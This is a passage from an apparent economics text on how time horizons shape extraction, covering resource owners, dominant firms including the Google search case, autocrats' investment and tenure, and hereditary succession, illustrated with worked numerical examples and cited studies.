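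As the discount rate rises, the owner's gain from keeping a breeding stock also becomes small long before it disappears. An owner who takes over a full stock of 1,000 tonnes can earn 1,000 coins by catching everything. At a discount rate of 2%, he does better to catch 600 tonnes at once and then 24 a year, which is worth 1,800 coins today. At 8%, the best plan is worth only about 1,012 coins, so he would do better to empty the fishery if guarding it against poachers cost even one coin a year.

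Fish cost more to catch as they grow scarcer, and this protects them much better than the owner's patience does. At a discount rate of 10%, an owner who pays to catch his fish keeps about 470 tonnes, because those fish would cost too much to find. As his discount rate rises further, the stock falls towards 300 tonnes, so an owner who cares nothing for the future leaves as many fish as rival boats would under open access.

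Hunting costs don't protect every species from extinction. Berck (1979) argues in *Open Access and Extinction* that extinction under open access depends only on two population sizes: the smallest that can survive and the smallest worth hunting. Suppose a fish stock dies out if it falls below 200 tonnes. At a price of one coin, boats stop fishing at 300 tonnes, so the stock survives. If the price doubles, fishing stays profitable down to 150 tonnes, and the stock dies out.

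Clark's result also weakens when selling the whole stock at once would push down the price, as it would for most monopolists. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) studied a sole owner who gains less from each extra animal as he sells more. If his discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, he still does best to exterminate it, but only when he starts with a small enough stock. Cropper also found that if the species needs some minimum number to survive, and few enough animals remain, extermination is the most profitable choice at any discount rate, because the owner would have to give up income for a long time while so small a stock recovered.

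### Insecure owners and idle oilfields

In the example of the 60 million barrels, insecurity makes owners sell oil faster, but pumping there is free. Real oilfields need wells and pipelines before they produce anything. Suppose a well costs 100 coins to drill and then pays 20 coins a year for ten years. At an effective discount rate of 10%, that income is worth 126 coins, so the owner drills. If fear of losing the well raises the rate to 20%, the income is worth only 86 coins, so he leaves the oil in the ground. A forest owner with the same fears needs only axes, so he has good reason to cut his trees sooner.

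Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, looked for this difference across countries. They had no direct measure of how secure owners felt, so they inferred it from investment. They used 3,225 yearly observations to estimate how a country's investment varied with its type of government and with events such as revolutions and constitutional changes, controlling for income, schooling and trade. Investment averaged about 16% of output, and it was 8.5 percentage points higher in parliamentary democracies than in otherwise similar monarchies. They combined the political effects into an index of ownership security and used it to predict what happened to forests and oil.

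Countries with more secure ownership kept more of their forests. Among 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, an increase of one standard deviation in the ownership security index was associated with a change in forest area that was 2.3 percentage points more favourable, about half the size of the average change. But the same increase was associated with faster extraction of oil, with 46% more wells drilled each year and 25% faster production from known reserves. The published article, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports large effects of ownership security on the use of both forests and petroleum.

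The evidence for forests comes from one five-year period. When Bohn and Deacon used a method that gives less weight to unusual countries, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. The oil results disappear when they allow for lasting differences between countries, partly because the index changes little over time within a country. But secure countries could still be pumping faster for other reasons, such as better engineers or cheaper loans.

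Bohn and Deacon also examined oil production in 25 countries separately, and the index had a significant effect in only seven. In three of these (Iran, Iraq and Oman), production was faster when ownership was less secure. That makes sense if the pumps are already installed and paid for, because an owner who fears losing the field can hurry to empty it. But the same fear may keep an owner from developing a new field.

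The argument also applies to governments. Bohn and Deacon expect unstable governments to invest less in the assets they own, for the same reason that an insecure ruler wouldn't dig the irrigation canal. Making such a government more secure could lead it to preserve its forests but extract its oil sooner.

### Customers as a stock

A dominant firm can also use up its customers, since high prices today may send them to rivals tomorrow. In 1971 the economist Darius Gaskins modelled a dominant firm whose smaller rivals grow whenever it charges more than a certain limit price, and grow faster the further its price exceeds that limit. Economists call the firm's pricing decision dynamic limit pricing.

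Suppose the firm can earn 200 coins a year indefinitely by charging the limit price. It could earn 800 in the first year by charging more, but rivals would then reduce its profit at a rate of 30% a year. The two plans are worth

200 / (ρ + h) and 800 / (ρ + h + 0.30).

The two options are worth the same to the firm when ρ + h is 10%. Below that rate the firm prefers the low price, and above it the firm takes the high profit while it lasts. The rate that matters is that of whoever sets the price, and managers whose pay depends on this year's profit may be less patient than the firm's owners.

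The dominant firm in Gaskins's model can change its price over time. It typically starts above the limit price and lowers its price as rivals grow, and a more patient firm starts lower. The model's weakness is that rivals react to today's price. A sensible rival would care about the price after it entered the market, which the dominant firm could quickly change. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1982 that a low price can still discourage such a rival if the rival takes it as a sign that the dominant firm has low costs.

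When changing supplier is expensive, firms often attract customers with low prices and charge them heavily later, according to Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's 2007 survey of research on switching costs. Suppose it costs a firm 10 coins a year to serve a customer, and it would cost him 30 coins to change supplier. In his second and last year, the firm can charge him almost 40 coins without losing him to a rival that charges 10. Firms therefore compete to sign him up. If their discount factor is 0.9, they value the second year's profit of 30 at 27 coins, so they will serve him free in the first year, at a cost of 10, and pay him up to 17 coins to join. If their discount factor is 0.5, they will pay him only up to 5.

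A longer horizon makes the opening offer more generous but doesn't change the price in the second year. If several firms competed for the customer at the start, he may pay no more over both years than it costs to serve him. A firm that was recruiting alone had no need to make a generous offer, and its customer still faces the high price later.

### Google's advertising prices

Google has long let people use its search engine for free. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to companies such as Apple to make that engine the default on their devices and browsers. It earns the money back from advertisers. In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

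Mehta found that Google could raise the price of these advertisements without considering what its rivals charged. Google sells them by auction, and it adjusted the auctions to raise prices in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary fluctuations. Google argued that the advertisements had also improved, and if they had, not all of the price increase was extraction.

The case fits Farrell and Klemperer's pattern only loosely, because Google attracted users with a free service and charged advertisers. Advertisers could easily advertise elsewhere, but they couldn't reach most of Google's users there.

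The Google case fits limit pricing even less well. Google had good reason to expect to be in business for decades, which in Gaskins's model would encourage it to keep prices down to deter rivals. But it kept rivals out with default contracts rather than low advertising prices. Judge Mehta found that these contracts excluded other search engines by denying them the users they needed to improve. A firm that can protect its future business by contract loses little of that business by charging more today. More generally, a long time horizon gives a dominant actor little reason to hold back when taking more now does not reduce what it can take later.

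In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. He later limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal soon afterwards. If the orders work, rival search engines will win more users, and advertisers who dislike Google's prices will have other places to advertise.

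## Can a longer horizon make extraction worse?

A longer horizon can make a ruler more harmful if the things that would enrich his subjects would also help someone replace him. Olson takes the hazard of losing power, h, as given when he argues that secure rulers take less, but rulers can change it. Heavy taxes may provoke a revolt, a palace guard may deter one, and a railway that carries grain to the capital can also carry rebels there. A ruler who expects a long future has more to gain from what his subjects will produce, but he also has more to lose if his rule ends early.

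### Taking less in order to stay

In *Limited Autocracy* (2005), the legal scholar Jonathan Klick argues that every politician, elected or not, trades present gains against a longer stay in power. A president who exploits his office too freely may lose the next election, and a general who does the same may face a coup. Klick adds this trade-off to Olson's model of the stationary bandit by letting the ruler's own choices affect how long he stays in power.

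Suppose a ruler has a discount rate ρ of 2% and a 2% yearly chance of losing his throne to a foreign invader, whatever he does at home. Taking money from his subjects adds a risk of revolt that grows with the square of the amount he takes. Taking 10 coins a year adds one percentage point to his yearly risk of losing the throne, taking 20 adds four, and taking 30 adds nine. The table shows the present value of his income, y / (ρ + h), where h now includes the risk of revolt.

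| Coins taken a year | 2% risk of invasion | 7% risk of invasion | 2% risk of invasion, with a palace guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 235 |
| 20 | 250 | 154 | 400 |
| 30 | 231 | 167 | 480 |
| 40 | 200 | 160 | 500 |
| 50 | 172 | 147 | 488 |

With a 2% risk of invasion, he does best by taking 20 coins a year. If the risk rises to 7%, he takes 30, because he may well lose the throne anyway. This agrees with Olson. But suppose the risk of invasion stays at 2% and the ruler acquires a palace guard that cuts the risk of revolt to a quarter of what it was. He then takes 40 coins, twice as much as before, which brings his yearly risk of revolt back to 4%. He can expect to stay for about 17 years, no longer than he could without the guard.

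How much this ruler takes therefore depends on why he feels safer. He takes less if peace with the neighbours gives him more years in power to protect, but more if a better guard weakens the one threat that was restraining him.

Sir Edmund Andros, the governor who declared New England's land titles invalid, seems to have reacted in the second way. *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators* (Goldberg and Milchtaich, 2013) reports that merchants lobbying in London had already got him recalled as governor of New York, and that he was slow to act on his new land policy, probably because he feared a revolt or another recall. In July 1688 the king sent him a new commission that did not criticise the policy and added New York and New Jersey to his territory. He began prosecuting leading landowners a week later.

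A ruler with too little security also harms the economy. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu 2005) models a selfish ruler who taxes people and invests in public goods. If citizens can hardly ever replace him, he sets taxes so high that they stop investing. If they can replace him easily, he keeps taxes low but builds little, because somebody else will probably collect the returns. The economy does best when he is moderately hard to replace.

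There is an exception in which easily replaced rulers do well. Citizens may tolerate high taxes as long as the ruler spends enough of the money on public goods, and remove him if he doesn't. Acemoglu thinks this best describes rich democracies, whose governments collect a larger share of national income than those of poor countries. Both sides must be patient, because a ruler who cared only about this year would keep the money and accept dismissal. A longer horizon does restrain the ruler here, because citizens can take away his future income.

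### Why a secure ruler might block a road

Public works can also threaten a ruler. Suppose a ruler with a ρ of 2% collects 100 coins a year. A new road would raise his revenue to 120 coins at no cost to him. But it would also help his opponents meet and organise, adding two percentage points to his yearly hazard.

| Yearly hazard without the road | Value without the road | Value with the road | Choice |
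|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 / 0.04 = 2,500 | 120 / 0.06 = 2,000 | blocks it |
| 8% | 100 / 0.10 = 1,000 | 120 / 0.12 = 1,000 | indifferent |
| 15% | 100 / 0.17 ≈ 588 | 120 / 0.19 ≈ 632 | builds it |

The road benefits the ruler only if it raises his revenue by a larger percentage than it raises his effective discount rate, ρ + h. It raises revenue by 20%. It also adds two percentage points to ρ + h, which is a 50% increase for the secure ruler but only about 12% for the insecure one, so only the insecure ruler benefits from the road.

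This is because the road brings in extra money straight away, while the added danger accumulates. For about nine years the ruler can expect to collect more with the road than without it. After that, the chance that he has already lost his throne because of the road outweighs the extra revenue. A ruler who will probably fall within a few years gives little weight to what happens after the ninth, and so does an impatient one. A ruler with a hazard of 2% and a ρ of 15% would therefore also build the road.

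The least secure rulers aren't necessarily the best builders. If the road cost 30 coins, a ruler would build it only if his effective discount rate were between about 13% and 52%. At higher rates he wouldn't expect to stay long enough to recover the cost, and at lower rates he would have too much to lose.

The ruler's subjects might try to pay him to accept the risk. If he collects a third of any increase in income, the road would leave his subjects with another 40 coins a year. At a discount rate of 2%, that is worth 2,000 coins to them, whoever is in power. The secure ruler loses only 500, so in principle both sides could gain, but neither could trust the other to keep its side of the deal, whether that was building the road or paying for it.

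In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that this lack of credible compensation is central to why rulers block growth. They call a ruler's fear of losing power through economic change the political replacement effect. In their model, a ruler can adopt a free technology that raises output and therefore his tax revenue. Citizens then learn how hard it would be to replace him and decide whether to do so. They are happier with a ruler who makes them richer, but the economic change may also weaken his hold on power.

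He compares his chance of surviving if he blocks the technology with his chance if he adopts it, multiplied by the growth in output. Suppose output would rise by 10%. The following survival chances fit the model, with the ruler's advantage over challengers three times as large if he blocks change:

| Ruler | Adopts | Blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.1 × 55% = 60.5% | 55% | adopts |
| Partly entrenched | 1.1 × 65% = 71.5% | 85% | blocks |
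| Highly entrenched | 1.1 × 95% = 104.5% | 100% | adopts |

The weak ruler gains no safety by blocking the technology, because citizens would often replace him with someone who adopts it. The highly entrenched ruler can survive the upheaval. The partly entrenched ruler would lose 20 percentage points of safety in exchange for 10% more revenue, so he refuses to adopt it.

Patience does not affect this choice. The ruler has to survive the upheaval before he collects anything, so a longer future raises the value of both options in the same proportion. The road brings him extra money before most of the danger arrives, so patience makes him more likely to block it. Whether farsighted rulers obstruct growth more than short-sighted ones therefore depends on how soon the money and the danger arrive.

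Acemoglu and Robinson use their model to explain why some of Europe industrialised late. They argue that landed aristocrats in Britain and Germany were secure enough to accept factories and railways, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were not. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austrian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Between 1800 and 1860, industrial output per person rose from 16 to 64 in Britain, from 7 to 11 in Austria-Hungary, and from 6 to 8 in Russia, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

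After losing the Crimean War, the Russian government changed its mind about industry, because a country without it could lose to one that had it. Russia then industrialised and, as the tsars had feared, unrest grew in its cities and revolution broke out in 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson add that landowners in both empires had more to lose because they earned large incomes from serfdom and similar arrangements.

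The weak point in this history is the measure of entrenchment. Before the Crimean War, the tsar had no parliament to answer to, and one could easily have called him more entrenched than any British government. His opposition to railways is part of the evidence that he felt insecure, so it can't also be an independent test of what insecurity leads to. Germany's early record is also less clear than Britain's. Germany had reached only 15 on the same scale by 1860, not far ahead of Austria-Hungary.

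Robinson (1999), in *When is a State Predatory?*, challenges Olson more directly. In his model, public investment makes society more productive but also helps people outside the ruling group contest power. Robinson finds that a regime may be more likely to prey on its people if it values the future more or has a more encompassing interest in the economy, because either gives it more to protect.

Some notorious rulers lasted for decades. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier point out that Mobutu ruled Zaire for 32 years, Trujillo the Dominican Republic for 31 and the Somoza family Nicaragua for 42. These cases count against the view that only short-lived rulers plunder, but they don't settle the question, because a ruler who survives for 32 years may have spent many of them expecting a coup.

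### When growth creates an opposition

A road helps a ruler's opponents organise, and growth may also create new opponents. In *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, Park (2024) models a dictator who can spend tax revenue on himself or invest it in infrastructure. Infrastructure creates skilled jobs, and parents pay for schooling so their children can compete for those jobs. Schooling also makes young people more likely to hold democratic values and join protests, so the dictator's investments gradually make his overthrow more likely.

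In a poor country the ruler invests heavily, because he has few educated opponents and much future revenue to gain. As the country grows richer he invests less, until he only replaces what wears out. The economy then settles at a middling level of development, although further investment would still be profitable.

Park then varies how many periods ahead the dictator looks. The dictator makes a new plan in every period, always looking the same distance ahead. Once he looks at least two periods ahead, each additional period of foresight lowers the level at which the economy settles, because he cares more about keeping the regime stable later and so holds back growth now. A dictator who looks only one period ahead may do even worse, because he ignores the revenue that today's infrastructure will bring in beyond that period.

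The road example gives a similar result. The ruler with a 2% hazard blocks the road if he considers his whole future, but he would build it if he ignored everything more than about 22 years away.

Park's result depends on educated people being more willing than others to join protests. If they are not, the economy in his model either develops fully or declines, depending on whether investment pays. If the regime is fragile at every level of development, the dictator plunders, much as Olson would expect. A dictator can therefore hold back growth because he looks far ahead, or fail to invest because he doesn't expect to survive.

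Citizens in the model live for two periods, one as young people and one as parents, so a period, taken literally, is about 25 years. A dictator who looks two periods ahead is then planning about 50 years ahead, which few real rulers do. The model also makes no general prediction about whether looking two periods ahead is better or worse than looking one period ahead.

Park contrasts North Korea, where rule is hereditary and the economy has stayed poor, with South Korea, where the general who seized power in 1961 had to keep changing the constitution to prolong his rule. Park suggests that having to do this may have shortened the general's horizon and so encouraged development. But the two countries also differed in their economic systems and trading partners, and South Korea's economy kept growing fast for most of the 1970s, even though a new constitution had removed the limits on the general's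 rule in 1972.

Park also predicts that China will develop less as Xi Jinping extends his rule beyond the ten years his predecessors could expect. China's growth has slowed, but its working-age population has also shrunk and its property market has slumped, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of Xi's longer horizon.

### When growth protects the ruler

Growth may instead make a ruler safer. It gives him money to buy off officers and local leaders, and gives more people a reason to avoid upheaval. Suppose the road lowers the ruler's yearly hazard by one percentage point instead of raising it by two. For the ruler with a 2% hazard, the value of staying in power rises from 2,500 coins to 4,000, so he would pay up to 1,500 coins for the road. For the ruler with a 15% hazard, it rises only from 588 to 750, so he would pay only about 160.

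With this change, a longer horizon again favours investment, perhaps too much of it. The secure ruler would pay more than 800 coins for the road just for the extra safety it gives him. He might make his subjects give up more consumption than they would choose to, because growth keeps him in power.

A poor country may never reach this stage. If its ruler will probably fall before growth can protect him, he has little reason to invest. He plunders instead, which leaves him with less money to buy support and makes him less secure. Two similar countries could then diverge because one started slightly richer or more stable.

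The evidence supports both assumptions about growth, each for a different threat. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that coups were much less likely in richer countries. Park cites research suggesting that growth makes autocracies more likely to become democracies, although he acknowledges that other researchers find no causal link between income and democracy. A ruler who mainly fears his own officers may therefore welcome growth, while one who mainly fears students and industrial workers may not.

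Rulers can also choose which kinds of growth to allow. A ruler may spend lavishly on a port that belongs to his allies but leave a rebellious province without roads, even if a road there would bring in as much revenue, because the port strengthens his supporters and the road could strengthen his enemies. His horizon could be equally long in both decisions.

### Fighting over a longer future

A longer future also makes power more worth fighting for. Game theorists use the term "the shadow of the future" for the weight people give to later dealings. They usually expect this weight to encourage cooperation, because someone who cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperating later. In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos showed that it can instead intensify conflict if winning today makes it easier to win tomorrow.

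Suppose two chiefs compete for a valley that yields ten coins a year. Each pays for soldiers, and each chief's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other spends z on a prize worth V, one more coin raises the first chief's chance of winning by z / (x + z)². He stops spending when that coin adds only one coin to his expected winnings:

V × z / (x + z)² = 1.

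If the chiefs are evenly matched, x equals z and each spends V / 4.

If the chiefs fight only over this year's income and start level again next year, the prize is ten coins and each spends 2.5. If the winner instead keeps the valley for good, the prize is worth 100 coins at an effective discount rate of 10%, and each chief spends 25. At 5%, it is worth 200 and each spends 50. The chiefs therefore spend more on fighting now when they value the future more, and the herders probably supply both the money and the soldiers.

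The result depends on today's winner keeping his advantage. If the chiefs start each year equally strong, a longer horizon can help them keep the peace. They could share the valley and get five coins each a year. A chief who attacked an unarmed neighbour could take all ten this year, but if they then fought every year, he would expect to gain only 2.5 a year after paying his soldiers. The truce can last if both chiefs have a discount factor, δ, of at least two thirds.

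A ruler already in power has the same reason to spend heavily on keeping rivals out. Goldberg and Milchtaich note that a dictator may confiscate his opponents' property to crush them, which weakens everyone's property rights. A farsighted ruler might order such a seizure even if it lowered his revenue for years, because it would protect his rule for even longer.

### Evidence from long-serving rulers

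If longer horizons generally restrained rulers, property should be safer under autocrats who stay in power longer. Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Olson tested this in 1996. They measured property and contract rights partly with ratings prepared for foreign investors and partly by the share of a country's money not held as cash, since people who trust banks and courts keep less cash. They found that these rights were more secure under autocrats who had been in power longer.

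Later studies are less favourable. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden reported in 2015 that economies tended to grow more slowly the longer a leader had been in office, especially in Africa and the Near East. In *Political Life Cycles* (2024), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find that the longer leaders stay, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the more of what they hand out consists of private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption.

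The findings can be compatible, because a long-serving ruler may protect the property of businesses that pay him and still neglect schools and roads. But all three studies measure how long leaders have been in power, while the theory concerns how long they expect to remain.

How long a ruler has held power is a poor guide to how much longer he will stay. If his risk of losing power is the same every year, the two are unrelated, and a ruler who is growing old may expect to stay for much less time than when he began. A decline in public goods late in a long reign could reflect a long horizon, because the ruler has become too secure to need popular support, or a short one, because he is ill and has stopped caring about the future.

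The rulers who last also differ from those who fall early. Suppose half of all rulers face a yearly hazard of losing power of 2% and half face one of 15%. After ten years, about 82% of the secure rulers remain in power but only 22% of the insecure ones, so almost four fifths of the survivors are secure. If the secure rulers block roads and the insecure ones build them, long-serving rulers will have worse roads, even though no ruler has changed his policy.

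Good policy may also lengthen a reign. A ruler who respects property may survive because merchants support him, which would produce the pattern that Clague and his co-authors found even if he never thought about the future. Extraction can also change without showing up in tenure at all. The ruler who acquired a palace guard took twice as much as before and could still expect to stay for 17 years.

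Joseph Wright came closer to measuring expectations in a 2008 study of foreign aid to dictatorships. He estimated how likely each regime was to fall and used that risk as a proxy for its time horizon. Aid was associated with faster growth in regimes likely to last and slower growth in those unlikely to last. This fits Olson's argument, but the conditions that make a regime likely to fall could also make aid fail.

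An unexpected death ends a ruler's tenure at a time that has little to do with the economy. In a 2005 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 deaths of leaders from natural causes or accidents and found that growth often changed markedly after an autocrat died, so individual autocrats evidently matter. But a successor differs in abilities and aims as well as horizon, so these deaths don't isolate the effect of the horizon.

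Close elections allow a cleaner comparison, though only for politicians whom voters and courts can restrain. Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci (2017) compared Italian towns where the mayor had barely won another term with towns where he had barely lost. Towns that kept their mayor got worse results when they bought goods and services. Coviello and Gagliarducci suspect that officials and local firms learn to collude over time. If so, a long stay in office can do harm even when it doesn't change how far ahead the official plans.

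The comparison of New England's two governors comes closer to isolating the effect of an unelected ruler's time horizon. Colonial governors had less control than kings over their powers and terms, and they could rely on the king's army against a revolt. Goldberg and Milchtaich conclude that the length of a governor's expected stay mattered less than whether it had a foreseeable end. In their model, a governor who knows he is very unlikely to stay beyond a certain number of years confiscates everything he can at once, even if he expects to serve for several more years. A governor whose expected remaining time never shrinks may never confiscate, however short that time is.

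That differs from the case of the cattle chief with a known departure date, who did best by waiting until his last day to sell the herd. His cattle kept breeding regardless of what was coming, but landowners act on what they expect. If they know that the governor will seize their land in his last year, they stop improving it the year before. He then has less reason to wait and seizes it a year earlier, which the owners can also foresee. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to his first day. Joseph Dudley expected to stay in Massachusetts, so he had no such final year.

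## Can settled succession make rulers plan beyond their own lives?

Every reign so far has been limited by the ruler's lifespan. A ruler near the end of his life has little reason to spare what he won't live to enjoy, unless he cares about whoever comes next. Economists call this the last-period problem. A settled succession can ease it, because a ruler who is confident that his son will succeed him has more reason to preserve what his son will inherit.

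### What an heir is worth

As before, h is the yearly chance that a reign ends. Let q be the chance that the ruler's chosen heir then takes over, and θ the weight, between 0 and 1, that the ruler puts on the heir's gains compared with his own. If the throne pays y a year, its value V to the ruler satisfies

ρV = y − hV + hqθV.

The left side is the yearly return the ruler requires from something worth V. The right side is his income, less the expected loss when the reign ends, plus the expected value to him of his heir's reign. Solving for V gives

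V = y / (ρ + h(1 − qθ)).

With ρ at 2% and h at 5%, an heir can more than double the value of the throne:

| Heir | Effective rate | Yearly income multiplied by | Value of 10 coins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 14 | 143 |
| q = 0.5, θ = 0.8 | 5% | 20 | 200 |
| q = 1, θ = 0.8 | 3% | 33 | 333 |

The chief who could sell his herd for 150 coins would sell it if he had no heir, but keep it if his son had just an even chance of succeeding him. Olson likewise expected a king who valued dynastic succession to plan further ahead. But the impatient chief with a ρ of 10% would sell with or without an heir.

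Heirs matter most to old rulers. If the chief is so frail that he has a 25% chance of dying each year, and he has no heir, an income of ten coins a year is worth only 37 coins to him. If his son is certain to succeed him, and the son's position is worth the 333 coins in the last row of the table, he values his income and his son's future together at about 284 coins.

### The crown-prince problem

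The formula treats h as fixed, but naming an heir can change it. Without an heir, generals and ministers don't know who will rule next or whether he will keep paying them. They prepare to fight over the throne while the ruler is still alive, and one of them may try to seize it before the others do. An heir gives them someone to rally around. But the heir also gains from the ruler's death, and his rank helps him win followers. The political scientist John Herz called this danger from the heir the crown-prince problem in 1952.

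*Last Step to the Throne*, a study of conflict between rulers and their successors, describes a trade-off in how much power an heir has. An heir with too little may fail to take over when the ruler dies, while one with too much may seize power before then. But *The Prince—or Better No Prince?* (Konrad and Mui 2017) uses a model to show that an heir can also protect a ruler by standing in the way of other challengers.

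The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that the safest heir is a son, because he is young enough to wait. Suppose a ruler will live for another 15 years. His son is 20 and expects to live to 60, so he will reign for 25 years if he waits and 40 if he seizes the throne now. If failure means death, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 25/40, or about 63%. The ruler's brother is 40 and also expects to live to 60. He will reign for five years if he waits and 20 if he doesn't, so for him a coup is worth attempting at any chance above 25%.

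These figures weight distant years the same as near ones. At a discount rate of 5%, the son would attempt a coup with only a 39% chance of success. A young heir therefore protects his father only if the heir himself is fairly patient.

### Eight centuries of European monarchs

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states practised primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherited. In elective monarchies, the nobles chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the ruler's eldest brother inherited before any of the ruler's sons.

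| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share who fell to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap to successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Share whose sons succeeded them | 56% | 25% | 22% |

The second row includes murders, forced abdications and deaths in civil wars.

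These averages give a rough idea of how much succession rules could affect a ruler's horizon. Suppose a king has a ρ of 2% and puts a weight of 0.8 on a son's gains and none on any other successor's. If h is one divided by the average reign, and q is the share of monarchs whose sons succeeded them, the formula multiplies his yearly income by about 22 under primogeniture, 12 under election and 9 under agnatic seniority.

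Primogeniture spread while European states were also changing in other ways. When Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats, the age of the state and trends over time, the risk of overthrow was still 63% lower under primogeniture than under election. When they compared different periods within the same state, it was 66% lower. In those comparisons, rulers faced a higher risk under agnatic seniority than under election, so a ruler was probably safer with no clear successor than with one of his own age.

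The causes are harder to establish. A king may have been able to impose primogeniture because he was already secure, and comparing periods within a state doesn't rule this out. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only after it had produced at least one orderly succession, which leaves out laws that failed the first time. They found that monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to have fallen to rivals as monarchs whose sons did. But someone who overthrows a king will usually push the king's son aside too, so the overthrow may explain why a brother succeeded.

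A king's personal power may also account for part of the stability. In *Time is Power*, Abramson and Velasco used the random timing of natural deaths to study how a king's long reign affected his successor. Kings who had reigned longer were more often succeeded by their sons, and rivals deposed their successors less often. The effect of a long reign was at least as large as that of the succession rule. In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) compared more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe, concluded that Europe was not unusually stable, and emphasised marriage and inheritance customs.

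Orderly succession also benefited people outside the palace. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes a later study of 28 states by Kokkonen and Sundell, which used kings' natural deaths to show that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war and that primogeniture reduced this risk.

Primogeniture also had drawbacks. It put children and incompetents on the throne, and Kokkonen and Sundell found that it at first increased the risk of a foreign enemy deposing the king. That risk fell over time, and after 200 to 300 years primogeniture had become an advantage. No king could have planned that far ahead, but he could benefit immediately from being safer himself.

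Hereditary rule can also give a new ruler more reason to kill his relatives. In Egorov and Sonin's *The Killing Game* (2005), a ruler who spares a defeated rival may have to fight him again, while one who kills him is more likely to be killed if he later loses power. When only a few people can claim the throne, killing one of them adds more to the ruler's safety. The Ottoman sultans had no fixed order of succession among their sons, and in an extreme case, Mehmed III had 19 of his brothers killed when he took the throne in 1595.

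Greater security does not necessarily make a king take less from his subjects. If fear of the nobles was what kept his taxes down, primogeniture could let him take more, just as the palace guard let an earlier ruler double his takings. Abramson and Velasco's results give some reason to worry about this, because the successors of long-reigning kings were also less likely to face constraints from a parliament.

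### Growth under hereditary leaders

In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) compared economic growth under hereditary and other leaders between 1874 and 2004. They counted leaders as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country, which was true of 6.4% of leaders. Where courts, legislatures or other bodies constrained the leader only weakly, the economy grew by an average of 1.9% a year under hereditary leaders and 0.9% under others. The gap widened to about 1.8 percentage points when they compared leaders within the same country and adjusted for its income and worldwide trends. Hereditary leaders had no clear advantage where constraints were strong.

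Besley and Reynal-Querol explain this as an informal bargain. The nobles or officers who choose the next leader accept the ruler's child, even an unpopular one, as long as the ruler has governed well, so the ruler governs well to secure the child's succession.

In the heir formula, the ruler preserves the country's wealth because his heir will enjoy it, so his horizon is longest when the heir is certain to succeed. In Besley and Reynal-Querol's model, however, the ruler cares only whether his child holds office, not how much the office is worth. He governs well because the nobles might otherwise reject the child, so a guaranteed succession would remove his reason to do so.

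Besley and Reynal-Querol's evidence on how dynasties end supports the bargain. The chance that hereditary rule would end in a given year was normally 4.7%, but it was 2.6 percentage points higher when growth over the previous five years had been one point lower. This also suggests another explanation for the faster growth. If families lose power when the economy does badly, those that pass it on will tend to come from countries that were already doing well. Besley and Reynal-Querol caution against reading their results as causal.

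Growth is also an indirect measure of restraint, because a ruler may raise output and keep most of the increase. Besley and Reynal-Querol used a more direct measure of extraction, an index covering expropriation risk, corruption, broken contracts and the quality of law and administration from 1982 to 1997. Under weak constraints, hereditary leaders scored 0.13 better than other leaders on a scale from zero to one. When they extended a similar index to 2008, the advantage was weak in comparisons within countries.

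### Are kings more farsighted than elected politicians?

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe argued in *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001) that a hereditary king treats his country as private property. In his view, the king limits taxes and debts that would reduce the country's value because he wants to leave it to his children in good condition. An elected politician, he argued, controls the government only temporarily and can't sell it or leave it to anyone, so he spends what he can while in office.

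Under the heir formula with a discount rate (ρ) of 2%, a politician who has a 25% chance of leaving office each year and no stake in his successor values a steady yearly income at 3.7 times its annual amount. A king who has a 5% chance of leaving office each year (h) and a certain heir whose gains he weights at 0.8 values the same income at 33 times its annual amount.

But the comparison assumes both men can take what they like. A politician with a four-year term may want to empty the treasury, but courts, opponents and his own party can usually stop him. The king's long horizon gives him a reason to preserve only what he and his heirs can collect. In the earlier tax example, a perfectly patient ruler still took half of what his subjects produced.

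The property analogy also exaggerates how secure kings were. No court protected a king's title from his brothers, and nearly half of Europe's elective monarchs fell to domestic rivals. Even a hereditary king with sons could care more about an emergency than about his future credit. Philip II of Spain, for example, suspended payments to his lenders four times between 1557 and 1596.

Hoppe points out that governments took much less under the old monarchies. Public spending in western Europe was roughly a tenth of national income in the late nineteenth century and is well over a third today. But much of the increase pays for pensions, schools and health care, so it isn't extraction. Nineteenth-century governments also lacked today's means of recording and taxing wages.

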